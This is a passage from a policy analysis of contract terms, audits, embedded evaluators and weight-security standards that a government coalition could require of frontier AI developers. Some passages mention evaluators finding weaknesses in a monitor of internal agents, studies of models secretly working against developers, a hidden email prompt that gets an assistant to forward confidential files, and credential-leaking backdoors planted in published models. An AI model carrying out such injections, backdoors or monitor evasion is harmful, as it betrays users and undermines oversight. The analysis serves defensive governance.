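- The developer may remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding it dislikes, and the report states whether the removals affect its conclusions.
- Serious problems go to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in the worst cases to a government.

On-site evaluation may protect an AI developer's secrets better than remote access. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and have read-only access to the bank's systems. An AI developer could give evaluators the same arrangement on its own laptops, so no login or file would have to leave the building. But evaluators might overhear things outside their task and later take them to a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised,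 and a contract could impose a similar wait before an evaluator joins a rival developer.

Legal risk is harder to manage. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer would fear the same for an audit report. OpenAI has particular reason to worry because California's attorney general has sued it. ITPro reports that the suit describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. While audits are voluntary, developers that agree to them take on more legal risk than those that refuse. A term that applied to every supplier would at least remove that unfairness.

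Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to try a voluntary assessment, but it would be a mistake in a coalition's purchasing contract because it would protect the developer in the cases where the coalition most needs the report.

### From the September pledges to signed agreements

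On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Sam Altman promised the same employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit. Neither did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the direction was right but the details needed work.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic ultimately gave up any veto over METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic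 Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can still require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. The next table compares the agreements whose terms are best known.

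| Agreement | Length and access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Meant to be ongoing; roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited access to review one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic has to approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records | Apollo, subject to redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
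| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and tests | Transluce, but with no results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning about a model and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said. A coalition that read reports in confidence could insist on hearing such claims in full.

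The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, and OpenAI gives evaluators no access to its internal chat and limits whom they can talk to. His most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By the definition used here, OpenAI has accepted several deep evaluations but little auditing. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman's public pledge.

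OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. Some work has also taken place outside these agreements. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published on October 22, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5.

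The terms have improved quickly, at least for METR. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Four months later, METR could publish findings about Anthropic without approval. This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept deep access and independent reporting from an organization it knows and has chosen, but weaker evidence that the same developer would admit an auditor chosen by a dozen foreign governments.

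Independence also has a financial side. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. This still leaves METR dependent on the companies, since an assessor that loses access can no longer do its work.

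### The White House accord and the state laws

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has still had some effect. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. But if those agreements satisfy the accord, the accord requires less than Altman promised two weeks before it was signed.

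Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they comply with the law. They must, for example, publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit therefore concerns the whole company, and developers will have to pay for it whether or not a coalition asks for one.

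A developer that already has to host an auditor every year under Illinois law is more likely to accept a coalition's audit terms, since it loses less by answering a few more questions. A coalition could offer to start from the Illinois audit and pay only for what it leaves out, such as the handling of foreign governments' data. It shouldn't accept the Illinois report as a complete substitute, because the developer hires the auditor and an audit of compliance with Illinois law won't check compliance with a Japanese ministry's contract.

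AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a registry where AI auditors would enroll with the state and people could report them for misconduct. Such a registry would help buyers find auditors and give them somewhere to complain, but it wouldn't show that the auditors are competent. That would require accreditation, and Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

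### What GSA obtained

GSA's final clause gives the US government three rights that resemble an audit right but are narrower. The government can run automated assessments of a supplied model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of any material change that weakens safeguards, makes outputs more biased, or reduces performance or truthfulness. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. According to FedScoop, the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

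The first of these, a right to evaluate, lets officials put questions to the model but not to the company's staff, and doesn't give them access to training data or incident records. The clause also excludes AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The first right is worth copying for a coalition because it places almost no burden on the developer and gives legal backing to the repeat tests described earlier.

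The duty to give notice is more valuable, but the contractor judges first whether a change is material. If a developer retrains a model and its refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 99% to 97%, users get three times as many dangerous answers, yet the developer might call that a routine update. A coalition could set a numerical threshold, such as requiring notice whenever the failure rate on an agreed test rises by half.

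Suspension is the strongest of the three because the government doesn't have to prove a breach first. It also usually costs the developer little. After a termination for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million toward removal, which could cost much more if the agency had built its work around the model.

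The June draft protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. That protection probably survived, since many of the later changes also favored contractors, but this is hard to confirm because GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the two texts. The protection does no harm in a clause that only allows automated tests, but it could block real audits, because a developer can describe almost any internal record as a trade secret. A pooled term should let the auditor see secrets but bar it from passing them on, including to the governments that ordered the audit.

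### The limits of a contract

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) doubt that embedded evaluators will achieve much in their present form. They consider an evaluator with a desk and the right to publish to be just an auditor. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but they point out that bank supervisors have three things evaluators lack: they don't depend on the bank for their pay, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately stop the bank from doing something.

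For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish information about how they make decisions, such as who can stop a release. The next step would be a contract that gives an independent supervisor the power to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York banks' clearing house played a similar role, examining members and expelling those that failed. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer that would lose years of work in a halt can withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They therefore think lasting oversight will need a law.

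In the earlier worked example, the coalition's departure would cost the developer at most about $600 million a year. If an auditor finds that the developer has failed to delete some files, the developer will spend $5 million to fix the problem. But if the auditor finds a flaw that would take a 90-day delay of a global release to repair, at a cost of $1.23 billion, a purely commercial developer would rather lose the contract.

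This is a good argument against relying on contracts to halt dangerous training runs. It is a weaker argument against an audit right that checks compliance with the other four terms, because most breaches of those terms would cost the developer far less to fix than the coalition's business is worth. The coalition can also make withdrawal less attractive. Its contract could let an audit already under way continue for six months after termination, require the developer to preserve the relevant records for that time, and allow the coalition to announce that the developer left during an audit, which a bank or hospital using the same model would want to know.

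Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. That work may partly explain their skepticism about evaluators, but the point about incentives holds regardless.

### How European banks audit their cloud providers

European banks faced a problem like the coalition's years ago, when they were moving important work to a few large cloud companies. Regulators expected each bank to be able to inspect its suppliers, but hundreds of separate inspections of the same data centers would have been too much work for everyone involved.

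The European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines allow pooled audits. A bank that outsources a critical function must have an unrestricted right to inspect and audit the supplier, but it may do so jointly with the supplier's other customers, using their own staff or an outside auditor. It may also use certificates and reports that the supplier provides, though for critical functions it may not rely on these alone over time. Each bank stays responsible for its own conclusions. DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, has covered most such contracts since January 2025, and its rules also allow pooled audits.

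The best-known example is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started in 2017 and now includes dozens of European banks, insurers and other financial companies. Members contribute their own auditors to a joint team, which agrees on a list of controls, sends the provider one set of requests, examines the evidence and shares the results. The group has audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also relevant to a government coalition because many agencies buy frontier models through their clouds.

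The working method should carry over quite easily. Governments already have auditors who could join a shared team, and a single list of requests means less work for the developer's engineers. The division of responsibility is also useful. For example, a joint team can establish that a developer kept its logs for only 30 days, and each government can decide whether that is acceptable for its own work.

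The banks' bargaining position is harder to reproduce. A bank can tell a cloud provider that regulators won't let it buy without audit rights, and the provider can't avoid the requirement by selling to another bank. Coalition members can't make that argument unless their own governments pass a binding purchasing rule. Cloud auditors can also use established security standards, but hardly any standards exist for questions such as whether an AI developer searched properly for misbehaving agents.

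The banks also no longer rely on contracts alone. DORA gave EU supervisors direct powers over technology companies that are critical to finance, and in November 2025 they named the first group, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument that contracts can start oversight but a law is needed to sustain it.

### One shared audit or many national ones

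Suppose the coalition has twelve members and wants an AAL-2 audit of each developer every year. It could commission one shared audit, or each member could send its own auditor. The table uses invented figures, in which each audit costs $1 million, requires 20 staff interviews and has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak. As in the earlier case, one of 50 datasets contains government documents, and each auditor examines ten datasets at random.

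| | One shared audit | Twelve national audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees per developer | $1 million | $12 million |
| Staff interviews | 20 | 240 |
| Chance of a serious leak | 1% | About 11% |
| Chance of finding the dataset | 20% | About 93% |

Twelve auditors find more than one because they look in more places, but a coalition can get the same benefit by spending some of the savings from a shared audit on a larger sample. If examining all 50 datasets raised the fee to $5 million, the shared audit would still cost less than half as much as twelve separate audits. Small members could also afford their share, whereas a country that spends $100,000 a year on licenses can't pay $1 million for its own audit.

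Secrecy is another reason to share an audit, provided the audit doesn't produce twelve copies of a report containing secrets. The full text could stay with a small office of security-cleared staff from several members. Each government would get the findings about its own data and a summary that states the assurance level, the scope and any information the developer withheld. Public release matters less to a buyer than to everyone else, and developers have fought hardest over publication, so a confidential report to customers may be easier to obtain than the rights METR has.

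Auditor independence is the best argument for national audits. If one organization does all the audits, its mistakes mislead every member, and it may grow too friendly with the companies it visits each year. Charnock and colleagues note that few organizations can do this work, and several of those already depend on developers for access. A European member may also not want an American nonprofit to be the only organization that sees the evidence.

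A shared audit can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. The coalition should pay the auditor from a common fund. Auditing five developers at $2 million each would cost $10 million a year, or about $830,000 per member if twelve members split the cost equally. Contributions in proportion to spending would be fairer to small countries. The coalition should change the lead auditor every few years, allow developers to reject one only for a conflict of interest, and use the same methods for every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a modest scale, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single month-long exercise.

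Members could keep a right to audit separately, as European banks do, but use it only if a serious incident has affected them or the shared auditor has refused to investigate a specific concern. Developers would object to an unlimited right, because twelve members could then demand twelve audits.

An annual audit will be out of date for part of the year. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically once the facts behind them change. A coalition could apply this by requiring a short follow-up audit after a serious incident or a major change to how the developer handles government data. Other audit topics need their own timetable. For instance, checking how well a developer protects its model weights takes security specialists and perhaps a simulated break-in.

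A developer that fails an audit should face a penalty even when the coalition can't stop using its models. Termination is too drastic for a lapse such as deleting data late, and threatening it has little effect if the developer doesn't believe the coalition would follow through. A contract could give the developer 60 days to fix the problem and make it pay for a second inspection. If it failed again, members would keep using its models but withhold 5% of their payments until it passed. If the coalition pays $1.2 billion a year, the withheld amount would be $15 million a quarter, several times the cost of most audits.

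## Security standards for model weights

The other four terms lose much of their value once someone has copied a model's weights. A thief can run the copy on rented chips, train away its refusals and use it without monitoring. Theft is also far cheaper than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model of that generation would cost less than a cent per thousand words. The developer also cannot get the weights back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks at Meta and Mistral.

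### Who bears the harm

An attacker who steals a model's weights can use them to plan direct attacks on a ministry that uses the model. The attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the model's answer, and can try millions of variations unnoticed. Some prompts that manipulate the stolen copy will also work on the ministry's. For example, the attacker might find a sentence that, hidden in an email, gets the ministry's assistant to forward confidential files.

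But the ministry's service keeps running after the weights are stolen, and its documents aren't in them if the developer obeyed the ban on training on those documents. Most of the victims are outside the ministry, such as the hospitals and companies that criminals attack with the stolen model. They have no contract with the developer, and many have never used its products.

Suppose better protection costs a developer $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 2.5%. A theft would do $10 billion of damage, divided as in the table. All the figures are invented.

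| Who bears the loss | Loss from one theft | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through lost sales | $2 billion | $50 million |
| People and organizations in the coalition's countries | $3 billion | $75 million |
| Everyone else | $5 billion | $125 million |

The protection is worth $250 million a year to the world, but only $50 million of that goes to the developer, so a purely commercial developer won't pay for it. A ministry that would lose $10 million in a theft gains $250,000 a year from the protection, so it has no reason to pay either. The coalition's governments could cover the remaining $50 million of the cost and still gain more than they spend, provided they count damage to their hospitals and companies as well as to themselves. A purchasing office with a fixed software budget doesn't normally count that wider damage, so ministers would have to make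 the decision.

The buyers might not have to pay extra. In the earlier worked example, the developer would lose $600 million a year in margin by turning the coalition away, far more than the $50 million net cost of this protection. That holds only if the protection doesn't slow the developer down much, which depends on how ambitious the standard is.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defined five security levels, based on the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand, and suggested minimum measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

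| Level | Attacker | Typical added measures | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Central storage; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; tests by elite hired hackers | Two |
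| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone | Eight |

The limits on outgoing data work because weights are very large files. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. A system that answers 1,000 people at once, at 50 words per second each, sends only about 0.3 megabytes per second. In principle, a hardware limit can let the answers out while giving security staff weeks to notice a theft. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others expected it to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

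RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from each level to the next, but it didn't estimate the costs. When RAND (2024) announced the study, it named seven priorities, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. None was widely used, but RAND considered all of them feasible within a year. SL4 requires a developer to sacrifice productivity and convenience, and perhaps to change how it sets up its data centers. Some of the work for SL5 could take years. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it later.

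RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 security controls, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog that US agencies already use. The controls address 31 ways of stealing weights, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them within six to 12 months.

For SL5, the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first draft of the requirements that take longest to prepare. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, with so little outgoing network capacity that staff would have to carry large transfers out on encrypted drives. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed as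 individuals, so their involvement doesn't commit their companies to the draft.

The SL5 network has no outside connection, so it suits training, research and internal use. A ministry can't reach a model over the internet if the model exists only inside such a network. SL5 is therefore the wrong demand for an ordinary online service, even if developers learn how to achieve it.

A standard for weights also does not cover knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to discoveries about training methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A rival that copied a developer's best methods could train a similar model even if the developer had fully complied with a weight-security clause.

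### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks link security to what a model can do, but in different ways. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities it lists, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify a RAND level. It describes controls for highly capable models, including layered defenses, strict access management, and independent security audits.

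Anthropic introduced a standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers. Days earlier, it had amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

Anthropic has also changed its position on SL4. It now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research center unconnected with the GovAI Coalition of local agencies. Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. It did not lower any existing protection. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has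 separate chapters for industry-wide recommendations and the company's own roadmap.

If SL4 is right for the industry but would put a company that adopted it alone at too great a disadvantage, a coalition could reduce that disadvantage by requiring SL4 from every supplier. Some disadvantage would remain, because competitors that don't sell to the coalition could still move faster.

The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed, requires a developer to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The developer then adopts the measures in an appendix to the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. An earlier draft referred to RAND's SL3, but the final text leaves the developer to describe its own goal. The duty covers weights from training until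 the developer publishes or securely deletes them, so it applies to research systems as well as the service customers use.

### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have publicly checked hardly any of this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated the developers' security levels and noted that no developer had publicly stated its own. Babel's *FT: OpenAI посилює безпеку*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes how OpenAI keeps much of its technology on isolated computers, scans fingerprints at some doors and blocks internet connections that nobody has specifically approved. These details come from people at OpenAI, so they are company claims even though a newspaper printed them.

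The best outside evidence is a *Financial Times* report from December 4, 2026, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further, telling the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

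The precise rating rests on anonymous sources, which are normally weak support, but Anthropic has admitted the main point. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, called its security insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, though its remark about competitors is less reliable. It seems safe to assume that no major supplier could comply today with a clause requiring SL4.

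### Three ways to word the term

A coalition could require a named level, a list of measures, or compliance with the developer's own published standard.

| Wording | Acceptance | Verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach SL3 within 12 months" | Plausible for SL3, unlikely for SL4 | Weak, because assessors may honestly disagree | Arguments about what the level requires |
| "Carry out these measures, or equivalent ones" | Plausible if the list stays close to SL3 | Strongest of the three | The list goes out of date |
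| "Meet your own published standard" | Very likely | As good as the standard is precise | The developer can weaken the standard |

Requiring a named level lets the coalition specify the result it wants, which is that a given kind of attacker fails. But RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that determining which real systems meet them is challenging and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two competent inspectors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same developer, and the developer would cite the more favorable one.

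Hiring hackers to attack the system can't establish that it is secure either. A break-in would show that the defenses are too weak, but a failed attempt is little evidence that they are strong enough. If each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, three independent attempts will all fail about half the time.

Inspectors can check a list of measures more easily. They can verify, for example, that every copy of the weights is encrypted, and security assessors have worked with the NIST catalog for years. A coalition could use RAND's 262 controls as its starting text. However, an inspector may report that a developer meets 250 of them, which could be mistaken for 95% security. Attackers need only one way in, and RAND warns that extra effort against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. The contract should therefore allow no exceptions on perhaps a dozen measures, such as central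 storage and a program against insider threats, and give the developer a few months to fix anything else.

Developers would find it easiest to accept a duty to meet their own published standards, since they claim to meet them already. This would make those standards legally binding, but developers with weaker standards would have weaker obligations. If the contract referred only to "the developer's current standard", a developer could also change its obligations by amending the standard. Anthropic could have done this with its 2025 amendment on insiders, days before it released the model. To prevent this, a coalition should attach the version in force when the contract is signed and accept later versions only if they are at least as strict.

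A contract can also combine the wordings, much as the EU Code does. It can name the attackers the developer must withstand, list the measures inspectors will check, and treat the developer's own standard as an additional minimum. The coalition can update the list each year, so it doesn't have to foresee every new technique.

Cost limits the security level that any of these wordings can require. Rosen expects that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access could slow development. In the earlier example, each day's delay of a major release costs the developer about $13.7 million in margin. If the protection has a net cost of $50 million a year, the developer is better off leaving the coalition once the delay exceeds about 40 days. SL3 would probably stay within that limit because the leading developers are already close to meeting it, but SL4 could easily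 exceed the limit.

### What existing certificates leave out

Cloud companies and AI developers already show buyers three kinds of security certificate or report. A ministry cannot tell from any of them, in its usual form, whether the model weights are secure.

FedRAMP assessors examine the systems inside an "authorization boundary", roughly those that handle federal data or could affect its security. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and each organization chooses which parts of its business its certificate covers. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the security controls of a system that the company itself describes. Buyers mostly want to know whether their own data are safe, so developers tend to limit the scope of all three to the service that customers use.

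RAND considered five places where weights need protection: the systems used for training, for research, for the developer's own use and for the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. A developer could hold all three documents for its public service and still keep the same model on a research cluster that hundreds of employees can access, where a thief would naturally start. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said weights sometimes sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

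A strict ban on training with government data widens this gap, because there is even less reason to include research systems in the FedRAMP boundary if they never receive federal data. Even FedRAMP High, the strictest rating, is only one item in RAND's long list for SL4, so an agency would be wrong to treat it as proof of SL4.

The coalition can fix part of this by asking about scope. A developer can extend an ISO 27001 certificate to every system that holds a copy of the weights and describe its research cluster in a SOC 2 report, using auditors and procedures it already knows. The certificate and report still wouldn't show that the controls could stop a criminal group, because neither standard specifies an attacker that the controls must stop.

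Section 1513 of the US annual defense policy law directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and to CMMC, its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. They cover model weights, according to *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* by OSIbeyond, which sells compliance services. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

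This is the closest precedent for a weight-security term in a purchasing contract, and a coalition could accept the resulting certificate as partial proof of compliance. How much the certificate proves will depend on whether the Pentagon's framework covers a supplier's research systems or only those used for defense work.

### What an inspector would need to see

To check a list of measures, an inspector would need access to at least four things:

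- a register of every copy of the weights, including backups, compressed versions and copies on research machines
- the names of the people and programs that can read the weights, with the access logs
- the settings that limit outgoing data, and permission to try sending out a large dummy file
- the results of attacks by hired hackers, including weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed yet

The register is the most valuable of these, because strong protection for 19 copies does little good if the twentieth is easy to steal. It is also the hardest to confirm. If a developer has 4,000 storage servers and 40 of them hold a forgotten copy, an inspector who searches 200 at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one forgotten copy, the chance is 5%. The better method is for the developer to automatically search all its storage for files large enough to be a model,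 while the inspector watches and checks that no system has been left out.

Developers have good reasons not to show all this to ten governments. A thief who had the register, the access list and the unfixed weaknesses would know where to go, whom to bribe and how to get in. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes outside firms with access to information and people the organization has approved, and a security team would see an inspector as one more such person. RAND's measures for SL4 also treat details of the protection system as sensitive themselves.

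Some members may also have conflicts of interest. Most governments have intelligence services that would like a copy of the best American model, and France has a national developer that competes with the companies under inspection. OpenAI could refuse inspection even if it distrusted only one member.

A shared audit eases this problem if its reports contain less detail than those of other audits. The coalition would learn only whether the developer meets each measure and, if not, the deadline for meeting it. Members would have to trust the inspectors, but they could confirm that the inspectors visited, what they had access to and which of their requests the developer refused.

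Foreign inspectors may be unable to verify the upper security levels. Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers to vet their staff well enough for SL5. If a developer's defenses depend on classified US information, foreign inspectors will probably not be allowed to examine them. A coalition without the United States can therefore verify SL3 much more easily than the higher levels that would protect against state hackers.

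### A member that wants to host the model itself

Running a model on the government's own machines keeps data from the developer, but it also creates another place from which someone can steal the weights. If the developer protects its copies at SL3 and a ministry's data center reaches only SL2, a criminal group will target the ministry's copy. If twelve coalition members each host the model, they add twelve such places, and the developer doesn't control any of them.

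The duty to protect the weights also shifts to the government when it keeps a copy in its own building under its own guard. A clause requiring the developer to protect that copy makes no sense. The simplest solution is to impose the same list of measures on whoever holds a copy, and to let the shared inspectors visit the ministry too.

Compensation is harder to settle. In the worked example, a new model earns $5 billion a year in margin. If thieves stole it from a ministry that pays $20 million a year, the developer could lose far more than the contract is worth. Few ministries can legally promise to cover an unlimited loss. A developer might accept a cap on compensation for an older model but refuse to provide its newest one on any terms.

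RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services are willing to use state power against companies on their own soil. A developer asked to put its best model in a coalition member's data center therefore has to consider that member a possible thief, though developers are unlikely to raise this in negotiations.

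Locking weights to approved hardware may help a little. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE, which makes software for running AI in protected hardware. The weights arrive encrypted. Before the ministry's computer can use them, its chips must provide cryptographic proof of the computer's hardware and software. A key service releases the decryption key only if that proof meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions no longer hold.

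The scheme is still a preview, and users of the public version can test its logic only on made-up evidence, not on real hardware. It also can't detect an attacker who has physically extracted a key from a chip, and researchers have documented such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A government that owns the building has full physical access to the chips, so the scheme is better at stopping an outside thief or a careless administrator than a dishonest host.

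The key service's power to withdraw access also undermines one reason a ministry may want to host its own copy, which is to make sure nobody can cut it off. If the model needs a key from a service in California, another export order like the one in June could stop it as surely as if it ran on the developer's own servers.

Government hosting can improve security in one situation, when a military model runs on an isolated network. The government's data center may well be the safest place the weights are ever kept. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, and the SL5 draft bases its building requirements on American standards for rooms that hold such material. Defense ministries already run such facilities, and most AI developers don't. A coalition could allow hosting in facilities approved for secret information and require ordinary ministries to use a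 cloud that meets the listed requirements.

### A supplier that publishes its weights

Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and RAND sees no value in securing copies of a published model. A coalition term requiring every supplier to keep its weights secret would exclude those models without improving their security. Mistral is a French company that France's armed forces have chosen, so France would presumably refuse to join a coalition that adopted such a term.

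The term should cover the weights of any supplied model, except those the developer has deliberately published. This is close to the EU Code's approach. Mistral would then have to protect its unpublished models, as other developers would. The exemption should require deliberate publication because otherwise a developer whose model was stolen and posted online could claim that the duty had lapsed.

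A developer breaches the contract if a criminal copies its model's weights, but not if it publishes them for anyone, including criminals, to download. This inconsistency is tolerable for models that add little to what is already available. But if a model's theft would be a disaster, publishing it would be at least as bad, and a security clause can't prevent that. The coalition would have to rely on testing before delivery, and could decline to buy from a developer that published such a model anyway.

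A buyer of published models has a different security problem, which is knowing whether its copy is genuine. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia that someone may alter a model before it reaches the organization that runs it. Retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance, so users may not notice.

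Researchers have shown that it takes few resources to do worse than that. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's published Qwen models. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's login details. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Testing is unlikely to find such a change, since the tester would have to guess the trigger.

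Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise organizations to establish where a file came from before they test how it behaves. The publisher signs the file cryptographically, and the buyer checks the signature before running the model. For published models, a coalition could replace the duty of secrecy with a duty to sign. Signing would cost Mistral almost nothing, and any member could verify the signature in minutes. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher was honest, a concern that F5 Labs has raised about Chinese models whose makers rarely disclose their training data.

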